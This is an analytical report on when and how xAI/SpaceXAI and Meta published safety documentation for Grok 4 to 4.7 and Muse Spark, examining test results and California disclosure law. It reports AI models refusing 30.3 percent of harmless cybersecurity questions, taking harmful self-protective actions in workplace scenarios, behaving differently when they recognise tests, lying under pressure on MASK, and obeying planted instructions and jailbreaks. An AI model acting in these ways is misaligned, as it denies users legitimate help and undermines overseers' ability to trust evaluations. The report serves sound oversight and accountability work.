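The test scores need careful interpretation. The virology test includes questions with images, but xAI used only the text questions and didn't make clear whether the experts' score comes from the same set. Knowing the answers is also not the same as being able to make a weapon. xAI itself writes that a high score shows a greater capability to help with weapons development but "not necessarily increased risk". The chemistry evidence is more limited, consisting of a single multiple-choice test.

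Grok 4 solved about 17 of the 40 cybersecurity exercises. xAI concluded that it was still worse than a human professional at carrying out a whole attack, citing "third-party testing". In the first version of the card, xAI had named the tester as the UK AI Security Institute, but its August edit removed the name and kept the conclusion. Stein-Perlman did not know why and found the removal somewhat suspicious.

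The honesty test, MASK, has 1,000 questions. It puts the model in situations where a lie would be useful, then compares its answers with what it says it believes when asked separately. Stein-Perlman gives an example in which the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Grok 4 contradicted its beliefs on 43 percent of the questions, even with a system prompt instructing it to be honest.

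Grok 4 also refused harmful requests less often when it could use software tools. It answered almost none of them in ordinary conversation, but complied with 14 percent of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, where it had tools. xAI was advertising the model's skill with tools at the time, so this was one of the card's more useful numbers for businesses.

xAI left some dangers out. It did not test for help with nuclear or radiological weapons, on the grounds that governments restrict the necessary information and materials. Nor does the card report any test of whether Grok 4 could speed up AI research or get around its overseers, both of which Google had tested in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

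### Which safeguards users had in July

xAI describes its safeguards as safety training, instructions in the system prompt and filters on what users type. The instructions tell Grok 4 to refuse requests that clearly aim at serious crime and warn it about jailbreaks. The filters reject several kinds of request, including those about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse. xAI wrote that it had added filters for biological weapons because of Grok 4's strong scores in biology, and for chemical weapons because of its knowledge of chemistry.

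The near-zero figures in the table were measured with the extra instructions in Grok 4's system prompt, which seem to account for much of the result. xAI wrote that the model refused "far more harmful requests" with the instructions, and that the warning about jailbreaks "greatly reduces" the success of attacks, but it did not publish the rates without them.

The Grok 4 that people used in July probably lacked some of the safeguards described in xAI's model card. The card, dated 20 August, covers the versions "now available to our customers" and mentions "additional safeguards added to Grok 4" without saying when xAI added them. xAI publishes its system prompts, and the changes it announced in mid-July concerned surnames and opinions. According to Stein-Perlman, xAI apparently added the instructions against misuse in late August. The filters are harder to date. An anonymous user saw simple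 ones by 15 July, but the card describes filters on specific steps in making a weapon, and xAI may have added those later. Of these safeguards, only the safety training could have been part of the model from the first day.

Even the August safeguards may not have worked as described at first. About a week after the card came out, Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 still answered a direct request for help with making a chemical weapon, which he could not reconcile with an answer rate of zero. Some days later it refused. He considered whether xAI's test requests were unrealistic, perhaps because they all stated a wish to do harm, which a real attacker would be foolish to do. Another possibility, given when the new instructions seem to have appeared, is that xAI described some safeguards before they were fully in place.

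### Who was right in July

The card shows that xAI had run several tests of dangerous capabilities by 20 August, which supports Hendrycks on that narrow point. These may well be the tests he meant, since the card's references list him as a co-author of the virology test, MASK and AgentHarm. But they are ready-made tests that a company can run at short notice, so xAI could have run some of them after the criticism began.

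None of the results in the Grok 4 card has a date. A month later, xAI wrote in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it had evaluated that model's safety "prior to release". The Grok 4 card contains no such statement. The omission proves little, but it is strange after a public argument about pre-release safety testing. It also leaves open whether xAI kept its promise at Seoul to assess a model's risks before deploying it.

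The model card only partly resolves Barak's doubt about safety training. In it, xAI refers to "our safety training" but describes none in the passage on how it trained Grok 4. xAI was more specific about Grok 4 Fast and listed examples of correct refusals as part of the training material.

Marks had also asked whether xAI's results would call for additional safeguards. By xAI's own account they did, and it deployed the weapons filters in response. If xAI had the biology scores on 9 July, it released a model that it knew could outscore virologists, probably without protections that it later thought necessary. Otherwise, it released the model without knowing this. Hendrycks's denial makes it more likely that xAI had the scores. The critics may have been wrong that xAI ran no tests, but their worry about what it had released was justified.

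xAI published safety documentation for Grok 4 sooner after release than OpenAI had for GPT-4o. But OpenAI had at least given GPT-4o's first users an upper limit on the model's risk rating, while Grok 4's first users had only a one-word statement from an adviser.

### The framework published with the card

xAI published the final version of its Risk Management Framework on the same day as the card, about three months later than it had promised in the draft. In it, xAI (2025) sets two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie on fewer than half of the questions in MASK.

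Grok 4's 43 percent met the honesty condition. It is unclear whether the model met the other condition. xAI had built a set of biology and chemistry questions to test for it, but the model card reports a score only on a broader collection of criminal requests.

Stein-Perlman called the framework "dreadful", mostly because of the honesty condition. xAI uses that condition to judge the risk of losing control of a model, but he argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with that risk. The model in the zoo example lies because its instructions push it towards a sales pitch. Its lie is weak evidence of whether it would pursue aims of its own, and a model with such aims would have good reason to be honest during testing.

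The limit is also loose because evasive answers do not count as lies. Grok 2 lied on 63 percent of the questions and was honest on 14 percent, and most of the rest were evasions or refusals. A model could pass xAI's test by evading most of the questions, even if it almost never told the truth.

xAI concedes part of this. It admits in the framework that realistic tests are hard to build and that a model may change its behaviour when it recognises one. Stein-Perlman, for his part, accepts that the danger from misaligned models is very small for now, because they lack the abilities to do great harm. His objection is therefore less to the release of Grok 4 than to the prospect of xAI using the same rule for a much more capable model.

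He was disappointed by the card too, though he thought it mattered less. xAI's case that Grok 4 was a low risk in biology and chemistry depends on the safeguards, since the model plainly has the knowledge. He argued that the company should therefore have had people try to break them and published the results. A fixed list of requests cannot show whether a persistent user will get past the safeguards, and one reliable jailbreak makes the average score irrelevant. He also noted that Grok 4's hacking scores were well above the example thresholds in the February draft. xAI had dropped those thresholds from the final version, although the draft had never made clear what would happen if a model crossed them.

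xAI further claimed that its security was good enough to keep a motivated criminal group, or any other attacker short of a government, from stealing its critical model information. Stein-Perlman did not believe it. Even Google makes no such claim, he wrote, and xAI offered no evidence. On the day the framework came out, the press reported that xAI had accidentally made hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations public, and a week later Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code. When Stein-Perlman reposted his criticism, xAI had not replied.

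The two documents also conflict on how Grok behaves without safety training. In the framework, xAI wrote that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests" even without safety-specific training data. In the card, it described earlier versions of Grok as willing to help with serious crimes.

In its framework, xAI says it "may" publish test results "upon new major releases", so it did not commit to having a card ready next time. The company puts more weight on monitoring Grok in use. It argues that because Grok answers people publicly on X, it can spot problems and respond quickly. This works for faults that show up in public posts, as the antisemitic messages did, though only after people have seen them. It is much less useful against someone who asks about pathogens in a private conversation, and xAI acknowledges in the same document that outsiders rarely see how people use a chatbot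 in private.

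## Grok models after Grok 4

xAI kept publishing safety documents after Grok 4, although its framework had said only that it "may" do so. Members of the public had used Grok 4.20 for at least 35 days before the system card came out in April 2026, and Grok 4.5 for six days before its model card in July. Grok 4.6 had a card on launch day. There is no sign that the company explained either delay. California law could make a late document illegal from January 2026, but only for models above a certain amount of training compute, and the company has not published that figure for Grok 4.5.

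xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026, after Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it. On 4 October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, a few days after President Trump began promoting the term "super intelligence", according to Jalopnik's *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (2026).

### Launch dates and card dates

The launch dates for Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 in this table come from SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026) for developers.

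| Model | First public access | First card | Documentation delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Not in the release notes | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Grok 4 Fast | Not in the release notes | About September 2025 | Unknown |
| Grok 4.1 | Uncertain, probably November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | Unknown, possibly 0 days |
| Grok 4.20 | By 3 March 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | At least 35 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
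| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 days |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Uncertain | Unknown |

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, two days before a faster variant, Grok 4.1 Fast, reached the company's enterprise API. The release notes have no entry for the standard Grok 4.1. The card was on time if the public first got the model on 17 November or later, but late if there was an earlier test rollout.

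Grok 4.3 came out between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5, and it is unclear whether it had a safety document. Google Cloud's product page for the model, *Grok 4.3*, has a link labelled "View model card", but the link leads to Google's own catalogue of models, so it does not show that xAI published a safety document.

### Grok 4.20

xAI first released Grok 4.20 as a beta. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog, dates the second beta to 3 March 2026, so the first was earlier, apparently in February. A start date in February would put the delay somewhere between 38 and 65 days. Developers got the model through the API on 10 March, 28 days before the card.

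People who used the first beta were probably not using the version that xAI tested. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports most results for the "final deployed checkpoint", the saved version of the model that the company ended up releasing. The second beta had already changed how well the model followed instructions. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026) recorded API versions with "0309" in their names, which suggests a build from 9 March, later than both betas. xAI did not say in the card which build it tested or how it differed from earlier ones.

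This partly excuses xAI, because a card written in February would have described a model that xAI was about to replace. Google faced the same problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro and solved it by updating the card. The excuse is also much weaker after 10 March, when xAI was selling the model to developers.

xAI may have written part of the card before then. In one sentence, it wrote that "as of writing" the public could use Grok 4.20 in its web and mobile apps, without mentioning the API. This may have been an oversight, since xAI refers to the API elsewhere in the card.

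The eight-page card for Grok 4.20 covers more than the one for Grok 4. xAI added an automated audit, in which an AI system puts the model in invented situations and checks whether it helps with misuse, encourages a user's delusions or sabotages the people it works for. Grok 4.20 did better than Grok 4 on several of these checks. It encouraged delusions in 2 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for Grok 4 and 8 percent for Grok 4.1. It also lied on 27 percent of the questions in the honesty test MASK, down from 43 percent.

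Grok 4.20 did worse than Grok 4 on tests of misuse. It carried out 30 percent of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, up from 14 percent for Grok 4, and planted instructions hijacked it in 33 percent of attempts in AgentDojo, up from 2 percent. xAI printed Grok 4's scores next to the new model's in three of the card's four tables of results, but not in the table on misuse.

A change in the test setup could explain some of this increase. xAI had tested Grok 4 with extra safety instructions in its system prompt and did not say whether it had done the same for Grok 4.20. But a rise from 2 percent to 33 percent needs an explanation, and xAI gave none. It wrote that with safeguards, Grok 4.20 did not "pose significantly more risk than prior generations". A firm that had connected the model to its email in March would have wanted the AgentDojo figure more than any other in the card.

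xAI did disclose a related weakness that it found in the audit. Grok 4.20 follows system prompts more closely than earlier models, including prompts that encourage misuse. With such a prompt it cooperated with misuse in 32 percent of cases, twice Grok 4's rate.

In tests of dangerous capabilities, Grok 4.20 did about as well as Grok 4 on virology but solved 53 percent of the hacking exercises in CyBench, up from 43 percent. xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase the risk of cyberattacks because it did not outperform other developers' best models. This reasoning would allow a developer to release any model that is no more dangerous than its most dangerous competitor.

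xAI also ran all of these capability tests on a single copy of the model. Customers could choose a multi-agent mode, in which several agents work on a problem together, and xAI gave no dangerous-capability results for it.

Outside evaluators tested an early snapshot for scheming and for how well it refused harmful requests. xAI neither named them nor published their findings.

### Grok 4.5

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that SpaceXAI was launching Grok 4.5 more as a tool for coding and agents than as a consumer chatbot. Musk called it "an Opus-class model", referring to Anthropic's Opus models. Anyone could use it through the API or Cursor, a coding tool whose maker SpaceX had acquired.

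Park (2026) complained in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that SpaceXAI had published coding scores but no model card or safety results. The outlet Forkast describes Park as a "mind", so the author may be an AI system, but the dates support the complaint. Osmani, a developer, praised the engineering and hoped SpaceXAI would publish its safeguards and explain how it governed the model.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July and was online by 17 July, so it came six days after the model's release, or nine at most. Developers in the EU did not get access through the API console until 17 July, by which time the card was online. SpaceXAI does not mention the delay in the card.

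The card is 22 pages long, but SpaceXAI wrote that its "primary purpose" was to describe what the model can do, and about half of it covers coding, office work and research. The other half covers safety but leaves out several tests that xAI had reported before.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out harmful tasks with software tools (AgentHarm) | 14% | 30% | Not given | Not given |
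| Hijacked by planted instructions (AgentDojo) | 2% | 33% | Not given | Not given |
| Solved hacking exercises (CyBench) | 43% | 53% | Not given | Not given |
| Correct answers on hazardous biology (WMDP) | 87% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Lied under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% | 0.67% | 1.9% |

AgentDojo is the card's most serious omission, because SpaceXAI sold Grok 4.5 as a coding agent three months after reporting that planted instructions hijacked Grok 4.20 a third of the time. The company may have fixed the problem, but the card doesn't show whether it did.

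SpaceXAI changed its grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as a lie, so the fall in the lying rate from 27 percent to 0.67 percent does not show that the model became 40 times more honest. The change is reasonable in itself, as Stein-Perlman's zoo example suggests. But if the company also uses the new grading for the honesty condition in its framework, almost any model will pass.

SpaceXAI replaced CyBench with CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws in software. Grok 4.5 succeeded 80.4 percent of the time with its safeguards off. With safeguards on, it complied with 7.8 percent of the harmful requests in an internal set of hacking tasks, compared with about 23 to 25 percent for two competing models. It scored 65.5 percent on the virology test, on which human experts score about 22 percent. SpaceXAI called the model's biology knowledge "solid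 but sub-threshold" without saying what the threshold was.

SpaceXAI revised its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) six days after the date on the card. In the first version, Grok 4.5 had the highest CyberGym score of the three models shown, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had 0 percent because it had refused to take part. The revised version uses scores from the other developers' own documents. Opus 4.8's score rises to 78.1 percent, and two newly added models score higher than Grok 4.5.

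SpaceXAI also changed its account of the biology tests. It first wrote that it ran the test of hazardous knowledge with safeguards on, but later wrote that it ran the biology tests without safeguards unless it said otherwise. The scores stayed the same. A score with safeguards on could understate what the model knows.

The revised Grok 4.5 card has the revision date on its first page, unlike the edited Grok 4 card, but does not list what changed.

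### Grok 4.6 and 4.7

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day the model was released. SpaceXAI revised it five days later and this time included a list of changes. The changes include corrected results for the hacking requests, self-harm and MASK, so some of the safety figures at launch were wrong. The list does not give the old figures.

In the revised card, Grok 4.6 complies with 0.04 percent of the company's standard set of jailbreaks, compared with 0.73 percent for Grok 4.5. But it does worse on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, where the rate rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent. SpaceXAI named the safety framework behind its biology thresholds, which it had not done for Grok 4.5. It also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version and wrote that they had confirmed its cybersecurity results, but did not name them.

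Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it improved safety, but it is unclear whether or when the company published a model card.

### Whether the delays broke California law

If training Grok 4.5 used more than 10^26 computing operations and SpaceXAI had not published the required information by launch day, 8 July, the company broke California's SB 53 by releasing the model.

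The timing suggests that SpaceXAI broke the law. It was selling the model to developers on 8 July, so it could hardly claim that the release was mainly for evaluation, and the model card came six days later. The law does not require a model card, so SpaceXAI could still have met the deadline by putting the required information on another web page at launch, but Park found no safety documentation of any kind.

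The training compute is much less certain. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.6 as part of a "1.5T-scale" family that extends Grok 4.5. "1.5T" presumably means about 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, but gives no upper limit.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. For 1.5 trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. About 11 trillion tokens would be enough to cross it. But Park describes Grok 4.5 as a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, and only those count towards the estimate. If it used a tenth of them, it would need about 110 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Images, audio,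 video and later reinforcement learning would add to the total. Grok 4.5 could be above or below the threshold, so there isn't enough public information to tell whether SpaceXAI broke the law.

If the law applies, the company probably also had to provide the summary of catastrophic risks required of large developers, since Park reports that it earns over $2 billion a month from renting computers to Google and Anthropic. The maximum fine of $1 million is about 20 minutes of that income.

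Grok 4.20 may be the clearer case on timing. The law was already in force, and xAI sold the model through its API for four weeks without a card. xAI might argue that the beta was for evaluation, but that would not cover the API release. The model's training compute is just as uncertain, because the card gives neither the model's size nor the amount of training data. Timing is hardly an issue for Grok 4.6, because its card came out on time. Grok 4.7 is more likely than 4.6 to exceed the compute threshold, because Cursor, which helped train it, says it has a larger base model and a longer training run.

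No regulator appears to have acted on the late model cards. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, the only official who can seek a penalty under SB 53, opened an investigation of xAI in January 2026, but it concerned sexual deepfakes made with Grok, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California launches investigation into child porn on Elon Musk’s AI site* (2026). Oregon and Virginia later sued over similar images under their consumer protection laws (Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*). Bonta could be investigating the late cards without having announced it.

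xAI is challenging a different California disclosure law in court, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data. The company sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to speak, destroys its trade secrets and is too vague. It has since published a six-page training-data summary for the EU. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a lower court refused to suspend the law and that xAI appealed. If the appeal judges accept the free-speech argument and apply the strictest constitutional test, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including SB 53.

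## Muse Spark: a long safety report three weeks after launch

Meta released Muse Spark to the public on 8 April 2026, and its safety report is dated 28 April, 20 days later. The report is more than 150 pages long. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 22 days after release and had seven pages. Meta's main finding was that without safeguards, Muse Spark probably reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. At launch, Meta had told users only that the model was within safe margins, which was its judgement of the model with safeguards. In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and its safety report on the same day.

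### What Meta disclosed on 8 April

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit that Meta set up after its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025. Anyone could download the Llama models, but Meta kept Muse Spark on its own servers. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model powered the Meta AI assistant on the web and in its app from the first day. Meta planned to bring it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger in the following weeks, so the number of users probably grew before Meta published the safety report.

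Meta published two posts about the model that day. In the safety section of *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta wrote that it had tested the model before and after adding safeguards, and concluded that it fell "within safe margins across all frontier risk categories we measured given its deployment context". Kahn also reported that the model had refused 98 percent of the requests in a test about biological weapons. That figure is not in the text of the post, so Meta may have given it in a chart, possibly with other scores.

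Meta also disclosed that Apollo Research had tested a nearly final version of Muse Spark and found that it recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. Muse Spark often called a scenario an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it. Meta wrote that its own follow-up had found initial evidence that recognising tests changed the model's behaviour in a small subset of them, none about dangerous capabilities. The company did not consider this a reason to delay the release.

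The second post, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), introduced a revised safety framework called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework and a new type of document called the Safety & Preparedness Report. Meta wrote that these reports "will detail" its risk assessments, test results, the reasons for its deployment decisions and any remaining limitations. It did not say when the first one would appear.

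It is unclear what Meta told readers at launch about the Muse Spark report in particular. By late May, the launch post said that the full results "are available" in the report. That would have been false on 8 April if the report came out on its printed date, so Meta probably edited the post later.

Twenty days is a fairer count of the delay than zero, though Meta could argue for zero on the grounds that the launch post was itself a safety document. The post describes some tests, and Apollo's finding is a real result. But for most of the tests Meta gave only its overall conclusion, much as OpenAI did when it announced that GPT-4o scored no higher than medium. A reader could not tell from the post how Meta had tested the model for dangerous knowledge of biology or how well the model had done.

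### Why Meta rated the model "high risk" before safeguards

Under Meta's framework, a model is high risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of several threat scenarios. In one scenario, a small group with low or moderate skills becomes able to do complex chemical or biological work. In another, a well-funded group of experts produces a weapon as harmful as the worst known ones. Meta may release a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

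Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes two sets of tests behind the high rating. The first set covered dual-use skills, which are useful both in ordinary research and in making weapons. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which xAI also used, Muse Spark scored 49.7 percent, more than twice the human experts' score. Meta's earlier model Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1 percent. Muse Spark also found the errors in 87 percent of the laboratory protocols it attempted, compared with 65 percent for Llama 4 Maverick.

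In other tests, the model worked as an agent with biology software. It scored 97 percent on designing DNA fragments that fit together into a longer sequence. It scored 54 percent on a harder task, altering such fragments to get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, while keeping the fragments' function.

Muse Spark averaged 46 percent on five computational biology tasks, compared with 58 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta wrote that its model was on par with or above its peers on all but one of these tasks, but Meta's own chart shows GPT-5.4 ahead on all five, in one case by 100 percent to 60.

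Dual-use scores are hard to interpret because a good virologist would also do well on these tests. Meta worked with consultants at Faculty on a second set of tests covering the bottlenecks that usually stop an attacker, such as producing an agent or planning an attack without getting caught. Meta used a version of Muse Spark with far less training to refuse. Even that version often refused, so the testers added a jailbreak. They sampled up to ten answers for each task, and another AI model graded them against an expert-written rubric. Meta called a task "possibly enabling" if the answers earned at least half the points on average, and "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70 percent.

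| Type of bottleneck | Muse Spark: tasks at least "possibly enabling" | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

Muse Spark did worst on producing biological agents, where it reached the lower threshold on 4 of 11 tasks. The text of Meta's report gives the model's overall biology result as 53 percent, which is impossible with 16 tasks. The chart shows 8 of 16, or 50 percent.

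The bottleneck tests could overstate the danger. Meta left "critical failures", the mistakes that would ruin an attempt, out of the scores because the experts who designed the tests disagreed about which mistakes qualified. An answer could earn more than half the points and still contain an error that makes the procedure useless. The tests could also understate the danger, because the model had no internet access or other tools. A separate group of consultants read some of the answers and agreed that, without safeguards, the model could make an attack easier.

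The last column of the table shows that the best open-weight model Meta tested did almost as well as Muse Spark. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so an attacker whom Meta AI turned away could use that one instead. Muse Spark may therefore have added little to the existing danger. Meta did not lower its rating on these grounds. It concluded that it could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model would enable one.

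### Why Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower"

Meta's evidence for the lower rating is mostly about refusals. It ran these tests on Meta AI, the finished assistant with all its safeguards.

| Share of dangerous requests refused | Meta AI | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER, 501 requests about biological threats | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.7% |
| Meta's own requests about chemical weapons | 99.4% | 97.6% | 88.4% |
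| Virology test questions that experts say a model should refuse | 86.7% | 47.6% | 8.6% |
| The same for a test on human pathogens | 94.3% | 73.6% | 9.8% |

Meta also tried five standard jailbreaks, including one that hides the request in a poem. Meta AI still refused about 93 to 99 percent of the BioTIER requests. The average refusal rate across the languages most common on Meta's services was 97.8 percent.

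These are strong results but, as with Grok 4, a fixed set of requests is weaker evidence about a persistent attacker. Meta wrote that it planned to study biology and chemistry attacks that change after each refusal, so it had apparently not yet done so. It had tried such attacks with a more general set of forbidden requests, on Muse Spark without the assistant's extra safeguards. An AI attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6 percent of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6 percent against GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent against Opus 4.6. The rate for weapons questions in the finished assistant could be much lower, but the report does not show whether it is.

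Meta has other safeguards, including systems that monitor users' activity over time for suspicious patterns and deter repeated misuse. It did not describe them in detail because that could help people evade them. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders have to take part of the "moderate or lower" rating on trust.

The rating also depends on where people can use the model. Meta assessed Muse Spark as a chat assistant "without an API" and postponed a full assessment of a third danger, the development of new biological weapons by highly skilled groups. It assumed that the model's skill with biology software matters most when users can connect it to such software, for example through an API. But on launch day Meta also announced a private API preview for partners it had chosen. Its framework allows small trial deployments, but the published risk rating did not cover API access.

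### What users knew during the 20 days

| Subject | What Meta had disclosed by 8 April | What the report added |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after safeguards | "Within safe margins" | "Moderate or lower" in every area |
| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | No rating | "High risk" |
| Refusing dangerous biology requests | 98% on one test | Results from several tests, with and without jailbreaks |
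| Recognising tests | The highest rate Apollo had observed | Meta found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 tests |
| Harmful actions in invented workplace scenarios | No figure | 47.7%, compared with 0% for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 |
| Obeying instructions planted by an attacker (AgentDojo) | No figure | 11.7% of attempts, compared with 0.2 to 3% for three rivals |
| Refusing harmless questions about cybersecurity | No figure | 30.3% in the assistant's default mode |

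The most important omission is the model's high risk rating before safeguards. Users knew that Meta AI was good at refusing dangerous requests, but not that Meta considered those refusals necessary to prevent a possible catastrophe. Someone who found a working jailbreak in mid-April might have thought it was a minor embarrassment, although Meta had judged the model dangerous without its safeguards. Outside testers had found "a handful" of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them before launch, which implies that a few still worked on the first day.

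The workplace scenarios test whether a model will do something harmful to protect itself or its goals. At launch, Meta wrote that Muse Spark lacked the autonomous ability or "hazardous tendencies" needed to bring about the company's threat scenarios. The report is consistent with the claim about ability. Muse Spark solved none of ten exercises that required a complete attack on a network of several machines, although it could solve 70 percent of the individual steps. But the launch post gave little indication that the model took harmful actions in almost half of the workplace tests.

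Meta pointed out that these scenarios, like the test of planted instructions, mostly concern agents with access to outside tools, which Meta AI did not offer at the time. The 11.7 percent figure was therefore more useful to the API partners than to someone chatting with the assistant. The refusals in the last row affected ordinary users directly. An IT worker who asked Meta AI a legitimate security question had nearly a one-in-three chance of being refused, and no way of knowing that such refusals were common.

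### Whether the tests came before the launch

Meta argues that it ran the evaluations before launch and that only the full report came later. Both launch-day posts mention "extensive safety evaluations before deployment", and Meta describes the report as the evidence behind its decision to release the model.

The dates support much of this. Kahn's 98 percent figure, published on launch day, matches the BioTIER result in the report, and Apollo's finding was also public that day. Eight days later, University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) stated that Meta had used PropensityBench, a test that university researchers helped develop, before the public release, though the university may have been repeating what Meta told it. The choice of rivals is only weak evidence. Meta compared Muse Spark with GPT-5.4 and not with GPT-5.5, which Apollo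 Research's *Scheming research* dates to 23 April, but that was five days before the report, too late to repeat the tests with GPT-5.5.

The model versions are less clear. Meta used the final version of Muse Spark for the capability tests "where possible" and the version with less refusal training where refusals would have hidden what the model knew. It wrote that the results for the Meta AI assistant reflect the assistant's behaviour "near the time" of launch, which could include the days just after. The report's description of the set-up has no dates for individual tests. Meta is also inconsistent about its system for detecting cyber misuse, writing in one place that it had deployed the system and in another that "we are deploying" it.

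Meta gave early versions of the model to a small percentage of its users before the wider release, when it had completed only "preliminary" assessments but had already turned on the chemical and biological safeguards. It did not say when this happened. These were ordinary users rather than recruited testers, so one could reasonably count the delay from then, which would make it longer than 20 days. But nobody could sign up for the trial, so 8 April is the first day any member of the public could choose to use Muse Spark.

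The end date is also slightly uncertain. Apollo lists its Muse Spark assessment under 26 May, four weeks after the date on Meta's report. Apollo probably just added its own entry that day, but if Meta didn't put the report online until then, the delay was 48 days.

Meta had probably finished the main tests by 8 April. It says it introduced safeguards in response to the high rating and checked that they worked before the release, so it must have known the rating by then. Writing more than 150 pages takes time, and there may be a good reason the complete report was not ready. But that does not explain why Meta left the high rating out of the launch post, where it would have taken one sentence. Meta does not appear to have explained the delay.

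California's SB 53 may have required Meta to summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments by launch day. Meta did not disclose in either of its two posts how much computing power it used to train Muse Spark, but Kahn quotes the company calling the model "small and fast by design", so it may fall below the law's computing threshold. If the model is above the threshold, Meta could argue that the safety section of the launch post was the required summary.

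### Contemplating mode and Muse Spark 1.1

On 8 April, Meta also announced Contemplating mode, in which several copies of the model work on a hard problem in parallel. Meta wrote that the mode "will be rolling out gradually" on the web version of Meta AI, but gave no start date. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 3 June. The first users therefore waited 56 days for the report if they got the mode on the day of the announcement, and less if Meta released it later, with no wait at all if Meta held it back until June.

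The June report suggests a later start, since Meta ended its summary with "We therefore release Muse Spark Contemplating". But Meta had also used the word "releasing" in April, so this is not conclusive. The April report covered the assistant's Instant and Thinking modes, so if anyone had Contemplating mode in May, they were using a mode Meta had not yet documented.

Meta gave the new mode the same ratings, high before safeguards and moderate or lower after them. The mode was slightly better at virology (51.9 percent, up from 49.7) and at finding errors in laboratory protocols (93.7 percent, up from 87.3). It was also somewhat easier to misuse, refusing 95.4 percent of the BioTIER requests, down from 98. Meta did not repeat the hacking exercises. It reasoned that the mode was available only as a chat, without the tools an attacker would need, and assumed that the mode's hacking abilities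 were the same as before.

Muse Spark 1.1 is the clearest evidence that Meta's timing improved. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated 9 July, and Fortune (2026) reported the same day that developers could use the newest version through an API, so the documentation delay is zero days. A small set of outside users had tried the model before the launch, but only in a limited trial.

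The timing mattered more for this release because developers could now connect the model to their own tools, and because it was much better at hacking. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9 percent of the exercises in CyBench, up from 65.4 percent for the first version. Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cybersecurity risk before safeguards, but judged the risk moderate or lower with them. Developers could read these findings on the day they got access, along with Meta's advice to limit which tools the model can use and to add their own safeguards.

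The July report also showed that Meta had fixed some of the faults it reported in April. Planted instructions now succeeded in 0.7 percent of attempts on AgentDojo, and harmful actions in the workplace scenarios fell from 47.7 to 1.1 percent. Results on some other tests may not be comparable between the two reports. For example, Meta gave the first version's jailbreak rate as 44.6 percent in April but 25.2 percent in July, presumably because it had changed the test or was reporting a different part of it.

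The July report was probably easier to finish on time because Meta reused its earlier methods and referred readers to the April report for the bottleneck tests, which it apparently did not run again. It is unclear whether Meta was as prompt with the reports for the later versions 1.2 and 1.3.

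## Does it matter whether the document comes at launch or later?

Timing matters most for the main findings. Risk ratings and known weaknesses are most useful on launch day, because many customers choose a model in its first weeks and outsiders cannot check results they haven't seen. The full report can reasonably follow a few weeks later, since requiring everything at launch encourages hurried work. Readers cannot tell from either date whether the developer finished testing before the release, which is often more important than when the document appears.

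### The case for publishing at launch

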